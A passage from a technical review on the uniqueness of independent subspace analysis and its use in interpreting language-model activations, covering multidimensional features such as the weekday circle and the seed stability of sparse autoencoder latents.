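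3. For some two values of u, every region of positive probability has a different probability under one than under the other, unless the region depends on s_I alone.
4. Each source in s_I has a group of observed variables whose only common source in s_I is that one.

If a solution fits the data, satisfies the same assumptions and has no more nonzero entries in its Jacobian than the true solution, then by the theorem its sources match the true ones up to reordering, an invertible function of each single source and an invertible function of each block.

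If there are only blocks, as in ISA, condition 2 does the main work. Let Δ be the log density for one value of u minus the log density for the first value. In any valid solution, Δ is a sum of one function per block. So if a and b are coordinates from two different blocks of a rival solution, the mixed derivative of Δ is zero:

Σᵢⱼ (∂²Δ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ)(∂sᵢ/∂a)(∂sⱼ/∂b) + Σᵢ (∂Δ/∂sᵢ)(∂²sᵢ/∂a∂b) = 0.

Only the derivatives of Δ in the equation depend on u. If u takes enough different values, the equation can hold only if their coefficients vanish, so each true block must depend on a single rival block.

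As printed, condition 2 is too weak for this argument when blocks have three or more dimensions, because it omits mixed derivatives such as ∂²Δ/∂s₁∂s₂ within a block. Lahat's exception gives a counterexample with two three-dimensional Gaussian blocks whose means vary freely with u and whose covariance matrices are always related by the same M. For a suitable M, 13 values of u can satisfy condition 2, but s₁ + M⁻¹s₂ and s₁ − M⁻¹s₂ are also independent for every u. Adding the mixed derivatives to the lists fixes the condition, which then requires at least 19 values of u for blocks of this size.

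Condition 3 has the opposite problem, because no two continuous distributions satisfy it literally. One can always combine a region that is more likely under the first distribution with one that is less likely, so that the combined region has the same probability under both. The condition becomes reasonable if it applies only to regions that can be defined in terms of the unchanging sources of an alternative solution.

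Dadgostari and Nazemi need fewer conditions because they assume that each experimental environment changes only one block. An environment multiplies the density of its block by exp(ρ), where ρ is a function of that block. Their theorem requires the gradients of these functions to span all directions in the block at almost every point, so a block of dimension d needs at least d environments. It also replaces irreducibility with the requirement that a block's environments can't be divided into two groups whose functions ρ are independent of each other.

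The source blocks are then the finest possible. Any other solution of the same kind either merges some of them or recovers the blocks up to order and a smooth invertible map within each block. For blocks of dimensions 2 and 1, three environments and a baseline can be enough, whereas Zheng and Zhang's condition requires seven values of u.

Side information can also divide a block further. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) compare classes that share some hidden concepts. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Under their assumptions, comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the other concepts, but not from each other. If the classes are diverse enough, every concept that depends on the class is identifiable up to an invertible function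 of that concept alone.

### Pairs that share a block

Paired observations can identify a block even without independence. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) considers pairs such as an image and a distorted version of it. The same function f generates both from hidden variables. The pair shares the variables c, called content, while the remaining variables, called style, may change. Content and style can depend on each other, unlike the blocks of ISA.

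Their main theorem assumes that f is smooth with a smooth inverse, that the hidden variables have a smooth positive density, and that every style variable has some chance of changing. An encoder g maps each observation to a cube with as many dimensions as c. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two members of a pair, E is the average and H is the entropy. The first term penalises any dependence on style, since style can differ within a pair. The second rewards outputs that are spread out, so the encoder can't map everything to one point. At the optimum, g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h.

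In simulations with five content and five style variables, the encoder's output predicted content with an R² of at least 0.98 in all four settings. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style. The higher value is compatible with the theorem, because style was then partly predictable from content.

### From a matrix to an arbitrary map

In the linear case, the freedom inside a block is an invertible matrix, or an orthogonal one after whitening. In the nonlinear theorems, it is any smooth invertible map, and finitely many parameters cannot describe all such maps. Fixing the block's distribution narrows this freedom much less than whitening does in the linear case. The entropy term above makes the encoder's output uniform on the cube, but every volume-preserving map of the cube keeps it uniform. In one dimension, the only such smooth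 maps are the identity and a flip, which corresponds to the free sign in ICA. In two or more dimensions, they also include infinitely many maps that swirl points around inside the cube.

| Property of a block | Linear mixing | Nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two observations have the same block value | determined | determined |
| How much information the block carries about a label | determined | determined |
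| Whether a curve of block values closes into a loop | determined | determined |
| Straight lines and midpoints | determined | arbitrary |
| Distances and angles, measured with the block's covariance | determined | arbitrary |
| Predictions of a linear probe fitted by least squares | determined | arbitrary |
| The block's separate contribution to x | determined | undefined |

The last row differs because f(s) is generally not a sum with one term per block. Changing one block moves x along a curved surface whose shape can depend on the values of the other blocks.

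If the days of the week are seven tight clusters on the circle, a smooth invertible map of the plane can move them to any seven positions, including a straight line in alphabetical order. If the data instead fill the whole circle, the map can only bend it into another closed loop, which keeps the order of the days, up to direction, but can change their spacing.

Stronger assumptions can recover the geometry. *SplitJEPA* (2026) trains a whitened representation to make predictions along trajectories, without reconstructing the observations. Under its assumptions, the representation is unique up to one orthogonal transformation within the block that stays constant along a trajectory and another within the block that varies. The proof shows that the best representation for prediction is linear in the true hidden variables.

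A Gaussian example suggests why. If each hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, the most predictable quadratic functions of these variables have a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81 with their own next values, so transforming the coordinates nonlinearly makes them harder to predict.

Training may also distort a block much less than the theorem allows. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulation where content influenced style, a linear regression predicted the true content from the encoder's output with an R² of 0.98.

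## Carrying the theorem over to neural network features, 2024 to 2025

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks usually assume that features combine linearly, so the linear uniqueness theorem is the relevant one for their work. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token. The activation has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early language model often used in experiments. If an activation x is a sum of contributions from features such as "this word is French" or "this word is a weekday", then x = As again, with the activation in place of the microphone recordings.

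The common version of this assumption gives each feature a single direction. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this version when they write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose units are called latents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that "linear representation" had covered two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second, which is the only one ISA needs, is that features add up and scale linearly.

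### When a feature counts as reducible

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, asked whether some features need several dimensions. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset. Let f be its value on a random active input. The feature is reducible if there are an orthonormal matrix R and a constant vector c such that

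Rf + c = (a, b)

and the density of (a, b) has at least one of these forms:

- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b), so a and b are independent.
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w · p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b) with w > 0, where δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0 and the two parts do not overlap.

In a mixture, a positive share of the points lies on a line, plane or other flat set of lower dimension. Engels and colleagues give the language of the current token, with one direction per language, as an example of a mixture, and the latitude and longitude of a place name as an example of a separable feature.

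Real data never satisfy either condition exactly, so they also define two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any choice of R can achieve. The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]),

which is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin slab. With ε = 0.1, a uniform circle scores about 0.22, and a feature with half its points on one line scores at least 0.5. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

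### The days of the week

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 25,000 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and sorted the latents into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's latents alone and plotted the principal components. In three clusters, the points formed circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months, and one for the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order.

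They picked out these clusters by eye, then checked whether they could have found them using the two indices. Ranked by the separability index times one minus the mixture index, the days of the week came 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the indices were combined another way, the months dropped to 105th. The scores are therefore useful for narrowing a search, but several clusters with no obvious interpretation scored higher than the days of the week.

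The circle is also only part of the feature. It appears in the second and third principal components, while the first measures intensity and sets the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues describe the full shape as a cone. Because of this dependence, ISA would have to put all three dimensions in one block.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Of the 49 combinations of day and number, Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B 29 and GPT-2 only 8, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic. In the two larger models, they fitted a plane in activation space where the days lie on a circle. They moved the point for one day to the position of another and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole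 activation. When they moved the point to arbitrary positions in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

This experiment doesn't require a preferred axis, because the modified activation would be the same if the days were numbered from Thursday instead of Monday.

### Two meanings of "irreducible"

"Reducible" has different meanings in ISA and in the work of Engels and colleagues. Theis defines a block as reducible if some invertible linear map splits it into independent parts. Engels and colleagues allow only rotations, reflections and shifts, and they add the mixture condition, which has no counterpart in ISA.

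The restriction to rotations matters when independent features lie at an oblique angle. Let u and v be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let f = (u + v, v), which is uniform over a slanted parallelogram. The first coordinate minus the second is u, and the second is v, so ISA splits the block into two single sources. But the coordinates of a uniform distribution over a region are independent only if the region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and no rotation turns a slanted parallelogram into a rectangle. No line contains a positive share of the points either, so f is an irreducible two-dimensional feature under the definition of Engels and colleagues.

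The error is smaller with the separability index, which is 0.36 bits for this parallelogram instead of 0. In their synthetic tests, Engels and colleagues treat values below half a bit as a sign that a feature is probably separable. Whitening would remove the discrepancy entirely, because an orthogonal matrix can always recover the independent parts of whitened data. Engels and colleagues instead subtract the mean and divide by a single overall scale, which leaves the angles unchanged.

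| Distribution in the plane | ISA | Engels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform circle | irreducible | irreducible |
| Uniform square | reducible | reducible (separable) |
| Uniform slanted parallelogram | reducible | irreducible |
| Two rays from a common point, one feature on each | irreducible | reducible (mixture) |
| Seven equal points on a circle | irreducible | reducible (mixture) |

The last row poses a problem for the weekday example, idealized as seven equally likely points. ISA can't split these points, because independent coordinates with at least two values each would give a composite number of points, and seven is prime. But the feature is reducible under the strict mixture condition, because any line through two of the points contains 2/7 of the probability. In GPT-2, the days do form clusters near the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. The feature counts as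 irreducible only because the mixture index measures reducibility by degree. At ε = 0.1, the index is 0.29 for the seven ideal points, not much above the 0.22 for the full circle.

### Features that exclude each other

Features that never occur together are common in language. The current word can be French or German but usually not both, and the previous token can't be both "the" and "of". Such features are strongly dependent, since the presence of one rules out the others.

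Suppose a quarter of all words are French, another quarter are German, and the rest are neither. Let z₁ be 1 for French words and 0 otherwise, and let z₂ be 1 for German words and 0 otherwise. The pair (z₁, z₂) equals (1, 0) or (0, 1) with probability 1/4 each, and (0, 0) with probability 1/2. Two independent coordinates that both vary must take at least four pairs of values, but this pair takes only three, so no linear map can split it into independent coordinates. ISA therefore puts French and German in one irreducible block.

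By the uniqueness theorem, the data then determine the plane of this block but not a basis for it. Directions inside the plane can still be meaningful. If the two features also vary in strength, the points lie on two rays that start at the point for "neither", one for French and one for German. An invertible linear map turns rays into rays, so every basis gives the same two rays in the activation space. This block therefore has preferred directions, unlike a uniform circle, and one can find them by looking at where the points lie.

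Ordinary ICA would still not recover both rays exactly. In the example, z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of −1/3, so whitening changes the angle between the French and German directions to about 70.5 degrees, even if the network stores them as perpendicular. An ICA program that searches only for perpendicular axes in the whitened data can align with one ray or approximate both.

A block can also have more rays than dimensions. Three mutually exclusive features can point in three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, but a basis of the plane has only two axes, so it can't have one for each feature. Days of the week are also mutually exclusive, because a token that names Monday doesn't name Tuesday. On the cone in GPT-2, the seven days are roughly seven rays in three dimensions.

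An SAE is better suited than ICA to finding such rays, because its dictionary can have more directions than the space has dimensions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that a dictionary must satisfy if no small change can reduce its loss, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active latents. Mutually exclusive categories with one latent each satisfy these conditions if their directions are perpendicular, or at any angle if each category is active on less than half of the data, as in the French and German example.

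Dorrell also found that as a dictionary gets wider, it assigns a latent to every ray of the data. For French and German, the number of latents would stop at two, but a continuous circle contains infinitely many rays. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a uniform circle. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active for any one point. Engels and colleagues comment that there is "no natural/canonical choice of feature directions" in this case.

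Olah makes a similar distinction. Each ray in a multidimensional feature has a fixed meaning, but in a continuous feature no ray is special, and treating every ray as a feature would give infinitely many features. Olah suggests looking for evidence of continuity by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early versions shifted towards the previous day on the circle, and the late versions shifted towards the next. In Mistral's weekday cluster, the word "weekend" also lies between Saturday and Sunday. So for weekdays, at least some positions between the seven rays are meaningful, as well as the rays themselves.

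### Searching for independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, base their method on mutual exclusion. They assume that features come in groups, that at most one feature in each group is active at a time, and that different groups are independent. This is an ISA model in which each block consists of rays.

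The method looks for an orthogonal matrix that rotates the activations so that consecutive blocks of coordinates form the subspaces. Within each subspace, it finds every point's nearest neighbour and adjusts the matrix to reduce the distances between neighbours. If a subspace contains exactly one group of features, its points lie along a few rays and have close neighbours. If it mixes parts of two groups, the points spread out over combinations of features from both, and their neighbours are farther away.

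The method can also be interpreted as making the subspaces more independent. Their total correlation is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole activation, and it is zero exactly when the subspaces are independent. An orthogonal matrix doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the sum of the separate entropies lowers the total correlation. Huang and Hahn use nearest-neighbour distances in place of entropy. This is only a rough substitute, because the standard estimate multiplies the logarithm of the distance by the dimension of the subspace, and they minimize the plain distance.

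The sizes of the subspaces are determined during training, which starts with many small subspaces of equal size. From time to time, the program estimates the mutual information between each pair, divides it by the pair's total dimension and merges the pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold. Choosing this threshold is the same tolerance problem that earlier ISA algorithms had with thresholds on cumulants.

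The training objective uses only distances, so it is the same for every orthonormal basis of a subspace, and Huang and Hahn therefore don't interpret individual coordinates. To find out what a subspace represents, they take one token's activation and look for other tokens whose activations point in nearly the same direction within the subspace. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of basis either.

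They first tried the method on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The features came in two groups of 20. In each group, no feature was active a quarter of the time, and otherwise one random feature was active with a strength between 0 and 1. The network learned to store each group in its own five-dimensional space, perpendicular to the other, and lost only about 6 percent of the variance. From the compressed activations alone, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly, as two subspaces of six dimensions. (The subspaces grew by merging pairs of coordinates, so a size of five was impossible, and two of the 12 dimensions were left over.)

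In this example, each group has 20 features in five dimensions, so no algorithm could give every feature its own coordinate. But the theorem treats each group as one five-dimensional source, whatever features it contains, and two such sources fit into 12 dimensions. Superposition within a group therefore does not stop the subspaces from being unique.

The clean separation depends on the settings. When each group was inactive three quarters of the time, features from different groups were rarely active together, and the network stored them in directions that were no longer quite perpendicular. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and with 400 in 64, the recovered subspaces closely but not exactly matched the true ones, mostly because training stopped at a local optimum.

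The true groups in GPT-2 small are unknown, so Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information, such as the identity of the previous token, that earlier research had already traced through the model. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with its contents from an altered prompt and measured how much the output changed. A Gini coefficient summarizes how concentrated the effect is, from 0 if all subspaces have an equal effect to nearly 1 if one has all of it. They computed it for the raw effects and for the effects divided by each subspace's dimension or variance, then averaged all the results.

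| Way of choosing the subspaces | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.56 |
| Principal components, in two orders | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Changing the starting year to 1701 in one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points. The same change in any of the other 12 subspaces lowered it by at most 5.4 points.

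The score of 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings, which Huang and Hahn chose using the same five tests. The others ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and two scored below the SAE clusters, so the advantage is real but probably smaller than the table suggests. With activations from a different collection of documents, the best setting scored 0.61. Whether features are independent depends on the text, so the same network can have different independent subspaces for different texts.

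The method also could not have isolated the weekday cone, because every subspace has at least 32 dimensions. Of the 11 subspaces in one layer, five mostly represented the last few tokens in slightly different ways, and two had no clear interpretation. If those five carry overlapping information, they are not independent, even though the method reduced their mutual information.

### Which assumptions fail in a network

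The uniqueness theorem requires an invertible mixing matrix, which superposition between blocks rules out. Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sum of far more low-dimensional features than it has dimensions, stored in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The matrix A then has more columns than rows, and the matrix B = A′⁻¹A, on which the proof depends, does not exist. For example, two planar blocks in a three-dimensional space share a line, so one can add any vector along that line to the first block's contribution and subtract it from the second's without changing x. Thus x does not determine the contributions, even when both planes are known. Sparsity can restore uniqueness if few blocks are active at once, but that requires a different theorem.

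The independence assumption also fails, since weekdays appear alongside months in dates and French words appear near other French words. Under the exact definition, a chain of such dependencies is enough to join all features into a single block, which would make the theorem true but useless. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from 2026, names both problems as limits on classical ICA, which needs as many sources as dimensions and assumes independence that a network's features may not have. Engels and colleagues require independence only on inputs where the features are all active. Features that never occur together meet this condition automatically, so French and German can count as separate features, but ISA does not exempt such features from its independence requirement.

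The theorem does not specify how to measure lengths and angles in activation space. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix L and the weights that read them by L⁻¹ leaves a linear layer's output unchanged but can change the angles between features. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats the representations of GPT-style models as determined only up to a linear map, or up to a rigid transformation after whitening. Engels et al. and Huang and Hahn instead use the ordinary geometry of the activations. Their rotations can find independent features only if the network stores them at right angles, and Huang and Hahn list this assumption as one possible reason some of their subspaces are hard to interpret.

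A method can still find interpretable directions when these assumptions fail. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA on a million activations per layer from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They whitened the data and searched for the rotation that made the coordinates least Gaussian. Human annotators could interpret many of the resulting directions, which responded to features such as word forms, phrase templates and topics. In tests of how well a few directions predict a concept, ICA was competitive with public SAEs.

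Liu and Han first divided each activation by its length to make the algorithm converge. This step is not linear, so even activations that fit x = As exactly would no longer fit it. The support for their directions therefore comes from the annotations and tests, not from Comon's theorem.

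## Whether single directions recur when a sparse autoencoder is retrained

Annotators can judge whether a direction is interpretable, but not whether other directions would have described the same activations equally well. Retraining tests this more directly. An SAE's initial weights are random and depend on a seed, so one can train a second SAE on the same activations with a new seed and compare the two dictionaries. If the basis inside a block is arbitrary, the second SAE should span the same subspace with different directions, whereas it should find the same directions again if the data or the training objective single them out.

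### Many latents do not return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs that differed only in their seed, each with about 33,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The latents come out in arbitrary order, as blocks do in ISA, so Paulo and Belrose matched them between SAEs with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

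Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

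Two Pythia runs shared only 42 percent of their latents, and two runs of a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. About 35 percent of the latents in a Pythia run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these unmatched latents were still interpretable, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima. They also suggest that if a network has nonlinear features, autoencoders trained from different seeds may split them into different directions. This suggestion is close to what one would expect from the ISA theorem, but they did not test it.

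Whether directions recur depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero. An older type adds an l1 penalty, the total strength of the active latents, to the loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared l1 SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 small and found a match above 0.7 for 94 percent of the latents.

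The title of Leask and colleagues' paper refers to a different problem, which arises when the size of the dictionary changes. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller units. Larger SAEs had latents with no counterpart in smaller ones, so the smaller ones were incomplete. To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The second SAE approximated each decoder direction as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304, and explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others.

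Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect of dictionary size with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that "blue square" needs only one active latent instead of two. If colour and shape are independent, ISA puts them in separate blocks. The "blue square" direction is then the sum of a vector from the colour subspace and a vector from the shape subspace, so it lies in neither. A change of basis within each block can't turn the six latents into the nine, so the freedom allowed by the uniqueness theorem doesn't explain the effect of dictionary size. Latents can also be highly reproducible without being basic units, since Leask and colleagues found both properties in the same family of SAEs.

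### Several ways to cover one shape

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that different random seeds produce different latents because "multiple equivalent bases or tilings" can represent the same manifold. They use "manifold" to mean a low-dimensional, usually curved shape on which a network places the values of one concept, such as a circle for the days of the week.

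For example, an SAE needs at least three directions to reconstruct every point on a circle around the origin, because its latents can't have negative activations. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by the same angle gives another exact reconstruction. With more latents, each can cover a short arc of the circle, and the positions of the arcs are also arbitrary.

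Bhalla and colleagues say that latents capture a manifold when a small fixed group of them spans its subspace, and tile it when each latent responds to only part of it. In SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, they mostly found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents per manifold. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well after there were more latents than dimensions in its subspace.

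Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with one another. The decoder directions were only weakly similar across SAEs, as were the patterns of active latents on random text. On inputs from a single manifold, however, the patterns gave very similar geometry. The ISA theorem would predict this, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of changing the seed, because the SAEs differed in design as well as in their starting weights. Also, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, any SAE that reconstructs its input well must preserve the geometry, so similar geometry would be likely whatever caused the directions to differ.

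### How often each latent comes back

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest seed experiment. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on the same billion tokens in the same order. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that latent's direction. The share of runs with a match estimates the probability that the latent reappears.

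The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. By this definition, 52 percent of the latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. A separate comparison across models in the same paper gives 45 and 8 percent for the same layer and dictionary size. Elsewhere, the unstable share ranged from 0.5 percent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47 percent in a large SAE on Pythia 160M. On GPT-2, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

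The unstable latents contribute little. They are active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the stable latents still had much more effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions.

The two groups also respond to different things. Automatically generated explanations contain the word "substring" for 39 percent of the unstable latents and 11 percent of the stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4 percent of the unstable latents and 32 percent of the stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar phrases. This difference would be surprising if most unstable latents were arbitrary axes of concepts like the days of the week.

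Recurrence measures something that explanation scores do not capture. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, yet many latents still received explanations with high scores.

### Whether the unstable latents share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different bases for the same region of activation space. Their main test takes the decoder directions of the unstable latents in one run and finds the r perpendicular directions that account for most of them. It then projects the unstable directions from another run onto the resulting subspace. If P is the projection from run a and X holds the unstable directions of run b as columns, the score is

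‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. The subspace from one run accounted for the unstable directions of the other runs almost as well as each run's own subspace did. In a second test, a linear classifier that learned to recognize unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on others.

The unstable latents occupy a large shared region. Their effective rank, which is roughly the number of perpendicular directions over which a set of vectors spreads, is 0.59 to 0.65 of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. For equally large sets of stable latents it is about 620. By comparison, the weekday cone has three dimensions. A region of 450 dimensions could contain many small blocks, each with its own arbitrary basis, or none, and the effective rank can't distinguish these cases.

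A shared region also has simpler explanations. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59 percent of the squared length of any set of directions, so the score is informative mainly for small r. All the runs also use the same activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Even latents with poorly determined positions would tend to lie where there is something left to reconstruct, and would therefore share a subspace across seeds. This is plausible because these latents have little effect on the reconstruction loss, so training does little to determine their directions.

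Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. Eighty of the features point in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features. Across seeds, the 80 features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

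Rotation inside the plane can't fully explain this result. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees, so each latent in the plane matches every direction in an arc of about 91 degrees, a quarter of the circle. To reconstruct the whole plane without help from other latents, an SAE needs at least three directions, with gaps of less than 180 degrees between neighbours. Their arcs cover at least half of the circle, so the probability of a match should be at least 0.5 even if every run rotates its latents at random. A probability of 0.25 therefore means that some of the latents point partly out of the plane, or that the SAEs reconstruct part of the plane poorly.

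Under the matching rule, directions in a small block with many latents can count as stable even when the data determine none of them. For example, if four latents are spaced evenly around a circle, every direction is within 45 degrees of one of them. The four latents would therefore count as stable under any rotation, even though their positions are arbitrary.

The artificial data also lack the ambiguity that the ISA theorem describes, because the 20 features in the plane are separate vectors that the data determine. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these vectors by selecting data points with exactly one active unstable latent, adding that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustering the results. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the SAE's own directions had. In this example, then, TopK training fails to find particular directions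 within the plane even though the data determine them.

Gerasimov and colleagues write that their results show a possible mechanism but do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises from it. A sharper test would take one block known in advance, such as the weekday plane, and compare its span and its axes across seeds. Seed tests of block-sparse featurizers come closer to such a test.

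### How an l1 penalty picks directions

TopK training is unstable partly because its loss can be the same for different sets of latents. Suppose a feature has strength 1 along some direction. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly with one latent along that direction, or with two perpendicular latents at 45 degrees on either side, each with strength 0.71. The TopK loss is the same for both, as long as the extra latent fits within the k active ones. An l1 penalty would be 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so training with it favors the latent that lies along the feature.

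Rotating the axes changes the sum of the strengths but not the reconstruction error, so the penalty on that sum favors some rotations over others. Like other sparsity rules, though, it favors no rotation when the data are distributed uniformly around a circle.

For two latents, Dorrell's condition for a local optimum of the l1 objective uses only the data points on which the first is off. It subtracts the second latent's overall mean from that latent's strengths on these points, then divides by the difference between the latent's overall mean and minimum. The negative of the cosine between the two directions must lie within the range of the results. If the two latents are independent and each is off at least half the time, the range covers −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed. If they are never off together, the range no longer reaches −1, so the two directions can't be closely aligned.

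Satisfying this condition does not make a dictionary unique, because the objective can have several local optima. Dorrell shows that every local optimum is global when a dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points. Just 1,000 data points would require about 500,000 latents, so the result doesn't apply to real SAEs.

In practice the penalty has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

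| Type of SAE | Average number of active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| l1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

With about the same number of active latents, the l1 SAE has almost no unstable latents but explains 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE. To explain 86 percent, the l1 SAE needs 91 active latents and the TopK SAE only 32. The unstable share of TopK SAEs rises with k, which would be expected if having more active latents than necessary allows more equivalent representations. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, has a smaller unstable share than TopK at the same explained variance, so the trade-off between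 stability and explained variance depends on the type of SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to measure reconstruction error in whitened coordinates, which gives weight to directions where the activations vary little. This reduced instability, but the SAEs explained much less variance. The second was to collect the latents that recurred across many runs and start a new SAE from them. This produced a more stable dictionary with almost no loss, but it requires training several SAEs first.

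The l1 results limit what one can infer from seed dependence. If an unstable TopK latent disappears under a different penalty, its instability depended on the sparsity method as well as the activations. Likewise, a latent may be stable because of the penalty, even if its direction has no special role in the network.

### Crowded latents recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many close neighbours changed less from seed to seed than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because if shared subspaces cause instability, every seed should find an isolated direction, while directions in a crowded region would have room to rotate.

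They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia 70M, a smaller version of the same model, and applied the 0.7 rule. A latent's crowding is the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82 percent of the time. Six statistics from the same run together identified the stable latent 87 percent of the time, while activation frequency alone identified it 61 percent of the time.

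The blind spot described above could explain part of this, because a latent in a crowded region has more candidates that might pass the threshold by luck. To test this, Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the crowding but destroys any real correspondence, and found that crowding no longer predicted matches. They also compared when the latents were active. The activations of a stable latent and its match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation near zero. In the most crowded tenth of the latents, the agreement was higher, at 0.95.

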